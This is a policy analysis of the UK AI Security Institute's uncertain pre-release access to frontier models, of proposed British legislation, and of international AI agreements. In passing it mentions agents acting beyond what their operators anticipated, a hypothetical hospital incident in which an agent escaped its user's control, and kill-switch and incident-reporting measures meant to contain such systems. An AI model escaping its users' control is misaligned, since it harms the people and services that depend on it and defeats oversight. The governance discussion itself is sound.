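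The security reason has some force. A model that finds software flaws could expose weaknesses in American systems, and each extra organisation that holds it is another place it could be stolen from. But the developers may be an easier target. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, said in October that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Britain also has systems to protect, and could not use Mythos 5.1 to look for weaknesses in them.

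The official also said that the policy had been for every new frontier model to undergo an American review first. But AISI had tested earlier Anthropic models before launch, including Mythos 5's predecessor in April. Perhaps the American reviews used to finish early enough to leave AISI time to test, or perhaps the policy was newer than the official suggested.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that AISI had not had access to Anthropic's model. Britain sought to reverse the decision through ministers. The Telegraph credited private lobbying by Narayan for the renewed access, which it said covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On 12 October Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the US to keep the access, and credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. He was "very confident" that AISI would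 be able to test the latest models. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that, when a reporter asked whether the deal would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the US restored access after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 9 September, 32 days before the reversal, and in that time Anthropic released a model that AISI had not tested.

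The practical loss is harder to estimate. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests until about the end of September, so it could not have run them on Mythos 5.1 straight away. It might still have tested the model's biological safeguards or looked for signs of misalignment. The American official did not mention AISI's July incident in the published reasons, although it would have been an obvious argument for keeping powerful models away from foreign testers.

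It is also unclear how much access the US restored. Developers may now share models with AISI before release, but public accounts don't show whether American officials still test them first. Suppose a developer has a model ready six weeks before launch, and AISI has to wait for the American review. If the review takes two weeks, AISI has four weeks to test the model. If it takes five and a half, AISI has three or four days, which is enough to try some old jailbreaks but not to develop new ones. In both cases, AISI could truthfully say that it had tested the model before release.

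### Whether access is fragile or AISI is valued

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted. The strongest support for this is that Anthropic appears to have interrupted that access in response to the September request, though none of the reports mentions a law or formal order behind it. AISI's memorandum with its American counterpart did not prevent the interruption, and AISI had no right of access to enforce. The two governments also still disagree about regulation. Narayan warned in the same October speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, while President Trump has argued that American developers should largely do so.

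The more hopeful reading is that the US backed down quickly because AISI's work is valuable. American developers get skilled testing for free, and the American government learns of faults that its own testers may have missed. A minister's lobbying would have achieved less without these benefits. The Straits Times took the change as a sign that the US was softening its stance on international AI safety.

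But the timing allows other explanations. The White House had demanded incident reports two days before the Telegraph's story, so the US government may have become more worried about AI in general and welcomed help from anyone competent. The American reviews of the September models may have finished. Britain may also have offered something undisclosed in return. The US government also has an alternative to AISI, since Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it review their models before release.

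AISI's test of Mythos 5.2 shows that access really did resume, but one model is weak evidence about the future. Suppose that if the US has decided it wants AISI's tests, each new model reaches AISI early with a probability of 95%, and that if it has only relented for now, the probability is 60%. For someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely, the probability of the first after n models in a row have arrived early is:

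0.95^n / (0.95^n + 0.60^n)

This rises from 61% after one model to 91% after five. The probabilities are invented, and the formula treats each release as an independent trial. Five releases during a few months of good relations would be weaker evidence than the formula implies, and one release during a trade dispute would be stronger evidence.

AISI could provide better evidence by publishing, for each release, how many days it had with the model, whether it could switch the safeguards off, and whether American officials had finished testing first. None of this would reveal a trade secret. The hopeful reading would become much more likely if the number of days stayed the same or grew, and particularly if a developer postponed a launch so that AISI could finish. Fewer days would support the pessimistic reading, even if AISI kept testing every model. A written American commitment would also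 help, though the 2024 memorandum shows that wording alone may not be enough.

Google DeepMind would be a useful comparison because it is based in London but belongs to an American company. Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic, while the Telegraph included DeepMind in its list of companies that had restored access. If DeepMind kept sharing models throughout September, AISI has at least one source that is less exposed to American pressure, but if it stopped, being based in London offers little protection from that pressure.

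For now, it is safer to plan around the pessimistic reading, even if both are partly true. Developers and American officials can value AISI's work and still deny it access to a model when another part of the US government objects. A foreign regulator that depended on AISI's results would have had none for Mythos 5.1.

AISI can reduce the damage from another interruption by doing more work that doesn't require anyone's permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it help build up British AI-testing companies, which the national accreditation body could then certify. They also suggest research on verification (ways to check whether others are keeping their commitments on AI) and on tracing what agents do. They think AISI could be an honest broker on these subjects because it belongs to neither the United States nor China. AISI can also test open-weight models. It found that these lagged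 closed models in cyber ability by six to ten months through most of 2025, and the gap has since shrunk. Testing them would show AISI roughly what the best closed models could do half a year earlier, but not whether the closed models' safeguards worked.

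## Whether British legislation would increase the institute's influence

Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test new models, so that its access would no longer depend on developers' goodwill. Labour promised binding rules for frontier developers in 2024, and a committee of MPs called for legislation in November 2026, but the business secretary rejected it less than three weeks later. A law would probably help AISI most by giving foreign regulators a British counterpart with powers like their own. It would help much less in a dispute like September's, when the objection came from the White House.

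Britain did not need an Act of Parliament to bring 29 signatories together at Bletchley or to take on its current role coordinating the Network. But in both cases it asked other governments only to share research and methods. If it asks them to put legal duties on their developers, they can reply that it has put none on Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

### From the manifesto to the present position

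Rough notes that Labour repeated its manifesto promise in the King's Speech of July 2024. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an independent public body. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee had raised concerns earlier that year about reports that AISI could not test some models that developers had voluntarily agreed at Bletchley to share.

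In 2025 ministers postponed the bill, reportedly to stay close to the new Trump administration. They then discussed a broader bill that would also settle how AI companies may use copyrighted work, but did not introduce it. In a Lords debate in January 2026, a peer complained that the government had "stalled" and left companies preparing for heavy rules that might never come (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

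Peers disagreed about what a law should contain. In June Lord Holmes suggested an AI bill covering every sector, and another peer wanted a committee of both Houses to take evidence first (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Harper (2026), a Conservative, opposed a single AI regulator and preferred to have existing regulators apply common principles.

The government's preference for regulating AI at the point of use became harder to justify that summer, when agents caused harm before they were released. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident. Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that agents had acted in ways their operators had not anticipated. Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who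 chairs the business committee, that he was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Narayan sounded less open to legislation at Labour's conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that he gave copyright as one reason, arguing that it was already illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit, but has probably not committed a crime. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would not apply to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

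The government's position changed again on 12 October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, adding that the government would not rely on law alone. He argued that expertise matters as much as legislation, recalling that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. But those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission, and AISI has no equivalent right to access a model without the developer's permission.

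Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty on 6 December, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He feared that Britain might legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also said that no single country could pass such a law.

The US state of California has passed a frontier AI law, so the last claim is too broad. It is more plausible if limited to compulsory government testing before release, which no Western government routinely requires. Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with Narayan's statement to Parliament that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess their own risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Without a legal duty on the companies, Britain can make its own assessment only if they cooperate.

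### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee began its inquiry on 13 October by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain the safety concerns that led them to leave. It put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind the same day, and then questioned AISI and government officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

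Its report followed on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British rules and makes recommendations on each. Most of the gaps already have an answer in somebody else's law:

| Gap in British rules | Nearest rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | California defines catastrophic risk; developers choose what level to accept |
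| Legal power to obtain access to models | EU |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Outside evaluators under the EU Code; Illinois audits from 2028 |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Californian safety plans must cover internal use |
| Safety evidence before release | Model reports under the EU Code |
| Compulsory incident reports | EU and California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
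| Power to restrict or halt deployment | EU |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | EU duties cover the most capable open-weight models, without a separate release test |
| Liability and redress | EU product liability law, which covers software from 9 December 2026 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California and Illinois |

The committee argues that powers over access, incidents and deployment are needed because voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that developers will give AISI early access, disclose incidents or act when AISI's assessment differs from their own.

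The committee also says that AISI is "not a regulator" and the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. This supports keeping enforcement separate from AISI's research. However, the committee wants both to protect the voluntary cooperation that has served AISI well and to create powers that might replace it.

Besides legislation on access, the committee thinks Britain may need a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. Its economic argument is that businesses and the public won't adopt AI they do not trust. Narayan made much the same point to MPs after February's AI summit in India, in a hearing published by UK Parliament. The dispute is therefore mostly over whether building that trust requires legislation.

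The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so its reply would be due in mid-January 2027. Reynolds's interview strongly hints at the answer on compulsory testing but did not cover all ten gaps. A minister could reject a right of access and still accept whistleblower protection.

Parliament has also asked for a different kind of AI law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls British law "patchy and confused" and points out that no single body coordinates AI regulation. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, prisoner profiling and facial recognition, and AISI does little work on these. Combining them with frontier testing in one bill would risk the kind of delay that copyright caused in 2025. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow frontier bill that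 leaves technical details, such as thresholds and reporting formats, for later. That seems better for AISI because Parliament could not keep rewriting an Act as testing methods changed.

### What other countries could take from a British law

If Parliament only filled gaps in British law with European and Californian rules, other legislatures would have little reason to copy the British version. A duty to let a public institute test each frontier model before release would be new. The EU AI Office can evaluate a model, but European law does not routinely require a government test before release.

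Forced labour reporting is an encouraging precedent. From 2012, California required large companies to disclose what they did about forced labour in their supply chains. Britain adopted a similar duty in its Modern Slavery Act 2015. Australia drew on the British law in 2018, and added a public register and rules on what the reports must cover. The British Act helped the idea spread even though it was neither the first such law nor the strictest. Australia and Canada now have AI institutes that work with AISI and also lack powers over developers, so they would be natural candidates to copy a British access clause.

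A law could also remove some of the obstacles AISI faces abroad. A British regulator, unlike AISI, could qualify for a confidentiality arrangement with the European Commission and promise to apply shared guidelines, as medicines regulators do.

### If an American developer refused an access order

Suppose an Act requires any company selling a frontier model in Britain to give AISI the final version four weeks before release. A Californian developer refuses, and a new regulator orders it to comply.

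The order would have a sound legal basis because the company sells to British customers. A law aimed at training would be much weaker. Breese recounts that when Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the use of its pictures, it had to drop its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The committee also says that most developers of advanced models are based in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach".

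The regulator could then fine the developer. American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines, so the regulator would have to collect from the company's British subsidiary or its British income. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information, and 4chan refused to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to refuse, since they have offices and paying customers in London. However, a British subsidiary may have no copy of the unreleased model, so its managers could not hand one over even under a court order.

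The stronger sanction is to keep the model off the British market. Call the developer's expected British sales V, the net cost of letting AISI test the model C, and the cost of any retaliation by its own government D. The developer complies if:

V > C + D

As an invented example, consider a developer that would lose £300 million of British business under the law if it refused AISI's tests, and would spend £10 million if it accepted them. It would comply if Washington did not object, but refuse if Washington threatened to cancel contracts worth £1 billion. At present, a company that turns AISI away keeps its British customers. Developers mostly cooperate anyway, presumably because free expert testing is worth more to them than it costs. The law would change the result when a developer expects an embarrassing finding and the American government has no strong view.

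Ministers must also be willing to carry out the threat. A ban would deprive British businesses of the model, including those that want it to find weaknesses in their own software. British users similarly lost an encryption feature in 2025, when Apple withdrew it instead of complying with a reported Home Office order to provide access to encrypted backups. American officials objected, and that August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had dropped the demand. Reports of a narrower order followed.

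That case only partly supports Reynolds. Apple argued that the order would make its customers less secure, whereas a safety test leaves the product unchanged or improves it. A developer that has accepted a similar demand from the EU would also find it hard to justify refusing Britain's. Britain would therefore be least likely to lose models if it asked for roughly what the Commission can already demand, in the same format, and most likely to lose them if it created a long approval process.

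Avoiding legislation has not guaranteed access either. Britain had no frontier AI law in September and still could not get access to Mythos 5.1. The Act in this example would not have helped, because Anthropic was not offering that model to British customers. Parliament could extend the duty to any developer with a British office, but a company could respond by moving its staff out of Britain, and the White House would have a stronger reason to object.

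### Whether legal powers would make developers less candid

British officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to models if a new regulator is created, Constantin reports, citing The Guardian. Their best evidence is how much access AISI has obtained just by asking. In May 2026 a minister told Parliament that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief. Some of what developers share would be hard to define in an Act. A court can order a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make the company's engineers explain a half-finished filter or suggest where it might fail.

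The European experience doesn't show whether legislation would increase the institute's influence. EU officials got Mythos-class models months after AISI did, which might mean that developers are warier of a regulator. But the Commission could not enforce its powers until August, and within weeks an EU agency was testing a newer version. Developers may have been responding to those powers, or they may simply have taken longer to set up secure arrangements with people they did not know.

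Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch already combines compulsory access with a reputation for candour. It can seize evidence and question witnesses, but it does not assign blame or fine airlines, and the law restricts the use of witness statements for other purposes. Recipients must answer its safety recommendations but need not accept them. Its inspectors have an advantage over AISI because they arrive after an accident, when everyone agrees that something went wrong. AISI has to persuade a developer of a problem that has not yet hurt anyone, often just before a launch.

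AISI could borrow the practice of keeping evidence separate from punishment. A developer might bring a prototype to AISI three months before launch for confidential testing. AISI finds a jailbreak, the developer fixes it, and the regulator never sees that report. Four weeks before launch, AISI tests the final version under the Act and gives the regulator the result. AISI would need an exception to confidentiality for an immediate danger to life, and it should tell developers exactly when the exception applies, since a vague one would discourage them from sharing anything early.

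### Three designs for AISI

Parliament could leave AISI as it is, or pass an Act that fixes its purpose and independence but gives it no power to compel developers. It could also create a regulator that gives orders and takes AISI's advice. These would work differently in practice:

| | AISI as it is | AISI under its own Act, without enforcement powers | AISI advising a separate regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
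| **A developer refuses a test** | AISI can ask again or say so publicly | AISI reports the refusal to Parliament | The regulator orders access and can fine the company |
| **AISI finds a serious jailbreak days before launch** | The developer decides what to do | The developer decides, but must publish or file a reply | The regulator can delay the British launch |
| **The White House asks a developer to withhold a model** | Ministers lobby Washington | Ministers lobby Washington | The developer faces conflicting demands, and ministers still lobby Washington |
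| **A new government loses interest** | Ministers can close AISI by announcement | Parliament has to change the law to abolish it | Parliament has to change the law to abolish the regulator, and AISI too if the Act covers it |
| **The EU AI Office wants to discuss a confidential test** | The developer has to consent | The developer has to consent | The regulator can seek a confidentiality arrangement with the Commission |

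The Tony Blair Institute favours the middle design. It wants AISI to become an independent technical body that advances the science of testing, promotes international standards and supports outside assessors. It warns that acting as a regulator would threaten AISI's trusted status. The middle design would reassure foreign partners who worry that AISI might disappear, but it would not secure access to any models, so it addresses only a small part of the committee's complaint.

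ControlAI, a campaign group, would go further than any of the three and make AISI the regulator. The advantage is that the powers would go to the body that already has the expertise, and the EU AI Office combines the two roles. But AISI could no longer offer confidential early tests, and developers would probably start sending lawyers to technical meetings.

A separate regulator would increase AISI's influence the most, provided the Act was narrow and kept early tests confidential. The regulator would need only a small technical staff if AISI did the testing. If it built its own laboratory, it would have to recruit from the hundred or so specialists at AISI, and Britain could end up with two weak teams. The middle design could come first, because developers have little reason to object to it and a later Act could add the regulator.

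### The bill already before Parliament

Reynolds opposes compulsory testing, so any change soon would most likely come through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the Lords in October. The bill mainly concerns essential services and their suppliers. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the government is considering whether to use it to identify serious AI incidents and near misses.

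According to written evidence published by UK Parliament, AISI would receive no incident data under the bill. The incident reports would record how much damage an incident did, but not how the AI system failed. In the earlier example of the Leeds hospital, officials might learn how many computers had stopped working without learning that an agent had escaped its user's control.

An amendment could require operators to state in incident reports whether an AI system was involved, and require the authorities to send copies of those reports to AISI. The duty would fall on organisations operating in Britain, so it would give American developers no reason to withhold a model. AISI would also get evidence without needing the developers' consent, and could use it to draft a common definition of an incident with other countries. It would still miss incidents that happened entirely inside a foreign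 laboratory.

Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the bill that would let the government shut down data centres if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. This might stop an agent running on British computers, but it would not stop the same agent running in Virginia. Closing a data centre could also cut off hospitals and banks that use it. Ministers would need somebody to tell them quickly which machines were involved, and AISI could do that only if it had already seen the incident reports.

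## Agreement between governments: the G20, the UN, the United States and China

British law cannot stop an AI agent running on computers in Virginia or Shanghai, so Britain needs the American or Chinese government to cooperate. So far, governments have mostly agreed to talk, share research and endorse broad principles. No international agreement obliges a country to have its frontier models tested or to hold back a dangerous model.

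### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Four summits have produced declarations from governments, and three of them also produced promises from companies.

| | Governments | Companies | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley, November 2023** | 28 countries and the EU agreed to identify shared risks | Leading developers agreed that governments could test new models before release | China did not join the statement on testing |
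| **Seoul, May 2024** | Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes; 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks | 16 companies promised safety plans | China signed neither text |
| **Paris, February 2025** | About 60 countries and organisations endorsed open, inclusive and sustainable AI | No joint promise on frontier safety | The United States and the UK |
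| **New Delhi, February 2026** | 86 countries endorsed voluntary cooperation on secure and trustworthy AI | Developers promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages | No leading AI power |

Governments committed to less as the number of signatories grew. In Seoul, ministers wanted proposals on risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit, but that summit focused on investment and access instead. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* observes that the appetite for significant regulation "appears to have waned" by then.

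Britain and the United States both refused to sign in Paris, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned against too much regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and said too little about national security. The United States did sign in New Delhi, but the head of its delegation said there that the country totally rejected global governance of AI. An American signature on a set of principles is therefore weak evidence that the United States would accept a rule.

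Companies' promises have had more effect than governments' promises. Rules in Europe and California later included safety plans like those companies promised in Seoul, but no government has made a summit declaration binding on itself.

### What the UN, the G7 and the Council of Europe have set up

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to the Korean news site iNews24. The panel has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI but may not recommend particular policies. When the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments.

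UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to go further. In September he proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and compared the need for it to Cold War rivals' need to manage nuclear weapons. Chan and Alden, of the think tank LSE IDEAS, warn that such efforts could be undermined if rival regimes led by the G7 and by China split technical standards, or if new UN bodies lack substance. The scientific panel will probably be useful to countries without their own institute. However, it has no right to test models, so it knows only what developers and institutes choose to tell it about unreleased ones.

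The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow it. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nobody checks the answers, and a company can leave whenever it likes. But the questionnaire gives developers in different countries a common format for describing how they assess risk, which makes it a small working example of interoperability.

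The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. Britain, the United States and the EU signed it in September 2024, but it binds only those that ratify it. The treaty would do little for frontier safety. Governments have to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but can choose how to deal with private companies. The treaty exempts national security, as well as most research on systems that are not yet in use. It contains none of the tests, limits or inspections that a frontier agreement would need.

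### The American and Chinese positions

Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI. *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he refused to "stifle growth" and said the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

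His government has also tried to stop other countries from creating new institutions. Before a G20 technology meeting on 1 September, a White House official said Washington would urge members not to set up any bodies to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Stan calls this argument procedural and thinks that makes it effective, because if there is no body to write rules, the United States never has to explain which rules it dislikes.

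China's public position is friendlier to international institutions than the US position. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that after the two leaders met in Washington in September, President Xi Jinping said AI should stay "under human control", while Trump intended to leave advanced AI regulation "exactly where it is". China supports a central role for the UN, and in 2025 it proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. At Bletchley, its vice-minister of science called for making AI available to the public "on open source terms", the South China Morning Post reported. This position suits China because its companies release many of the best open-weight models, but it would be hard to reconcile with a limit on releasing such models.

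The United States and China have nevertheless begun to deal with each other directly. In September they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a separate dialogue on AI in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House calls the November dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

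Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This commitment is broader than the one Xi and President Biden made in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

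It is unclear what the guardrails would require of a developer. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition, which they would need before they could limit it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China just before the meeting. Still, Trump has accepted a bilateral scheme despite rejecting a global one, so he seems to object mainly to international bodies and to rules that bind American companies.

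### Burnham's G20 plan and the Norwegian–Finnish call

Hours after Trump's speech, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the same assembly that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The aim is a single set of global principles and standards (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Burnham said that these should secure the transparency and access needed to prepare for risks and develop AI safely (B.T., 2026, *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*). The mention of access matters most to AISI, because if a G20 text endorsed testing by public institutes, AISI could cite it when a developer hesitated to grant access.

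The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It decides by consensus and cannot compel anyone. In 2019 its leaders, including Trump and Xi, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, but these had little visible effect on how companies developed AI.

*Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) points to a more encouraging precedent in the financial crisis, when Britain brought the leading economies together. At the London summit of April 2009, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board. The Board has no treaty basis or legal powers. Its members agree recommendations and review one another's progress, and national regulators turn the recommendations into rules. A similar body for AI would suit AISI well, because it could help write methods that regulators in other countries would then enforce.

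But the leaders in 2009 had just watched banks collapse, and they already had national regulators who could act on their agreement. Britain still has no such regulator for frontier AI. The United States would also have to drop its objection to new bodies. Britain could try to avoid that dispute by giving the work to an existing group, such as the Network that AISI coordinates. Eight of the G20's 21 members belong to the Network. China, India and Brazil do not, and they would have little reason to endorse a text they had no part in writing.

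The United States holds the G20 presidency before Britain. Its summit is in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026). The headline of a July report by Patrick (2026) in the South China Morning Post, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, described the United States as hollowing out the agenda. Britain's own summit is in Manchester in November 2027. If the Miami declaration opposed new AI bodies, Britain would have to spend part of its presidency reopening the question.

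Norway and Finland had launched a more specific proposal the day before Burnham spoke. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders ask for three things:

- companies should accept compulsory testing before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access;
- governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents;
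- UN members should explore a new international institution that could set standards, help verify that countries keep to them, and call governments together when models reach dangerous capabilities.

The first list of signatories covered 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later, and *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026) reported 26 by 25 September, still without the United States or China. The first list included a sizeable minority of the G20's members: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Turkey and the EU. However, the G20 needs all its members to agree.

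Britain was not on the first list either, and Burnham was criticised for it, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. He replied that the G20 plan could include initiatives such as Norway's. Signing would have meant endorsing a possible new institution just before his first meeting with Trump, who was about to denounce the idea. The call also asks for compulsory testing, which Britain does not impose and its business secretary has since rejected.

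On 12 November, the United Kingdom and Norway signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which they promise to look for ways for their initiatives to support each other. AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, will share good practice on security and testing. The statement creates no legal obligations.

Alongside its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a call for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, as part of the G20 presidency. A convention is a treaty, so the MPs on the committee are asking for much more than Burnham has promised. One year is also very short, given that the Council of Europe's negotiators needed about two years for a treaty with few precise duties, and then had to wait for countries to ratify it.

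### Three possible agreements

A useful agreement has to define the models or events it covers, set out what each government must do and by when, and specify how others would find out if a government didn't comply. It also needs a way to update definitions without renegotiating the whole text. The three kinds of agreement under discussion differ greatly in how many of these elements they contain.

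| | Shared principles | Common incident reporting and testing | Binding limits with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obligations** | Endorse aims such as human control and transparency | Report defined incidents to other governments within a fixed time; use agreed test methods and share results | Stop companies from training or releasing models beyond a limit without approval |
| **Checking** | None, or questionnaires | Comparing reports with other evidence; repeating some tests | Inspectors in data centres, records of chips, tests of models |
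| **If a country breaks it** | Criticism | Others stop sharing with it | Trade measures, such as losing access to advanced chips |
| **Likely signatories by the end of 2027** | Most of the G20, if the text creates no new body | Many Network members; perhaps the United States; China for incidents only | Probably neither the United States nor China |
| **AISI's part** | Advising on the wording | Drafting definitions, running tests | Developing methods of inspection |

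#### Shared principles

Principles are the easiest thing for governments to agree on and have the least effect, but a new text could still be useful if it went beyond repeating the 2019 principles. It could support early access for public evaluators, which would help every institute that depends on developers' consent. It could also request common definitions, which would give standards bodies and the Network a mandate from governments outside their usual membership.

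#### Incident reporting and testing

Incident reporting is the only measure that almost everyone has already asked for in some form. The White House wants reports from its own developers and has agreed to a channel with China. The Norwegian–Finnish call includes shared reporting, and Guterres wants the leading AI countries to share what they learn about emerging risks.

In the earlier hospital example, the developer's reports to American officials would not automatically reach Britain. Under an agreement, the American government would have to pass them on, perhaps within 24 hours if the agent was still active. Each country would need an office that can be reached at night, a common definition of an incident, and rules on keeping trade secrets. The definition of a "control incident" in the American guidance from October is a good starting point. The OECD has published a list of 29 facts that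 an incident report could contain.

Governments have written this kind of treaty quickly before. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a convention requiring countries to notify others of accidents whose effects may cross a border. The Soviet Union signed, and the convention came into force in October. Negotiators could work fast partly because the agency had issued guidelines on the same subject a year earlier.

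That supports the suggestion in Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) that an AI crisis could produce lasting international rules if governments prepare for it. The paper recommends "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks, modular agreements, and red lines agreed in advance. AISI could write much of the technical material for such a treaty now, without needing anyone's permission.

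The nuclear precedent also shows that a duty to report is weak without inspection. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that seemed to come from Russia, but no country ever reported an accident. An AI agent that breaks into foreign computers leaves no radiation for such stations to detect, so a government has a better chance of hiding the incident.

Agreeing on common tests with China is harder than agreeing on incident reporting, because Chinese institutes do not belong to the Network and have not taken part in the joint exercises that exposed differences in scoring. As a first step, Chinese and Network testers could run the same harmless benchmark on an open-weight model and exchange logs, so that neither side would have to reveal an unreleased product.

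#### Binding limits

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the 2025 paper that suggested institutes might specialise, also sets out a detailed enforcement plan. An international agency would check whether each country regulates frontier training properly. Countries without approved rules could not import the most advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join even if they disliked the rules. The United States and its allies might also carry out frontier training in a joint public-private project.

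Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a different treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers that train models above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would give AISI, which now asks developers for access, the power to stop them. The present Network would first have to admit China.

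Both plans depend on knowing who is training what, and a rough calculation shows how closely inspectors would have to watch. A modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run typically uses perhaps 40% of that. The time needed for a training run of C operations on n chips is:

C / (n × 0.4 × 10^15) seconds

A data centre with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws. One with 100,000 chips would need only 29 days, so an inspector who came once a year could miss the entire run. Inspectors would have to leave monitoring equipment on site or read the chips' own records. They would also have to distinguish training from ordinary customer use, and notice if a company divided a run between several sites.

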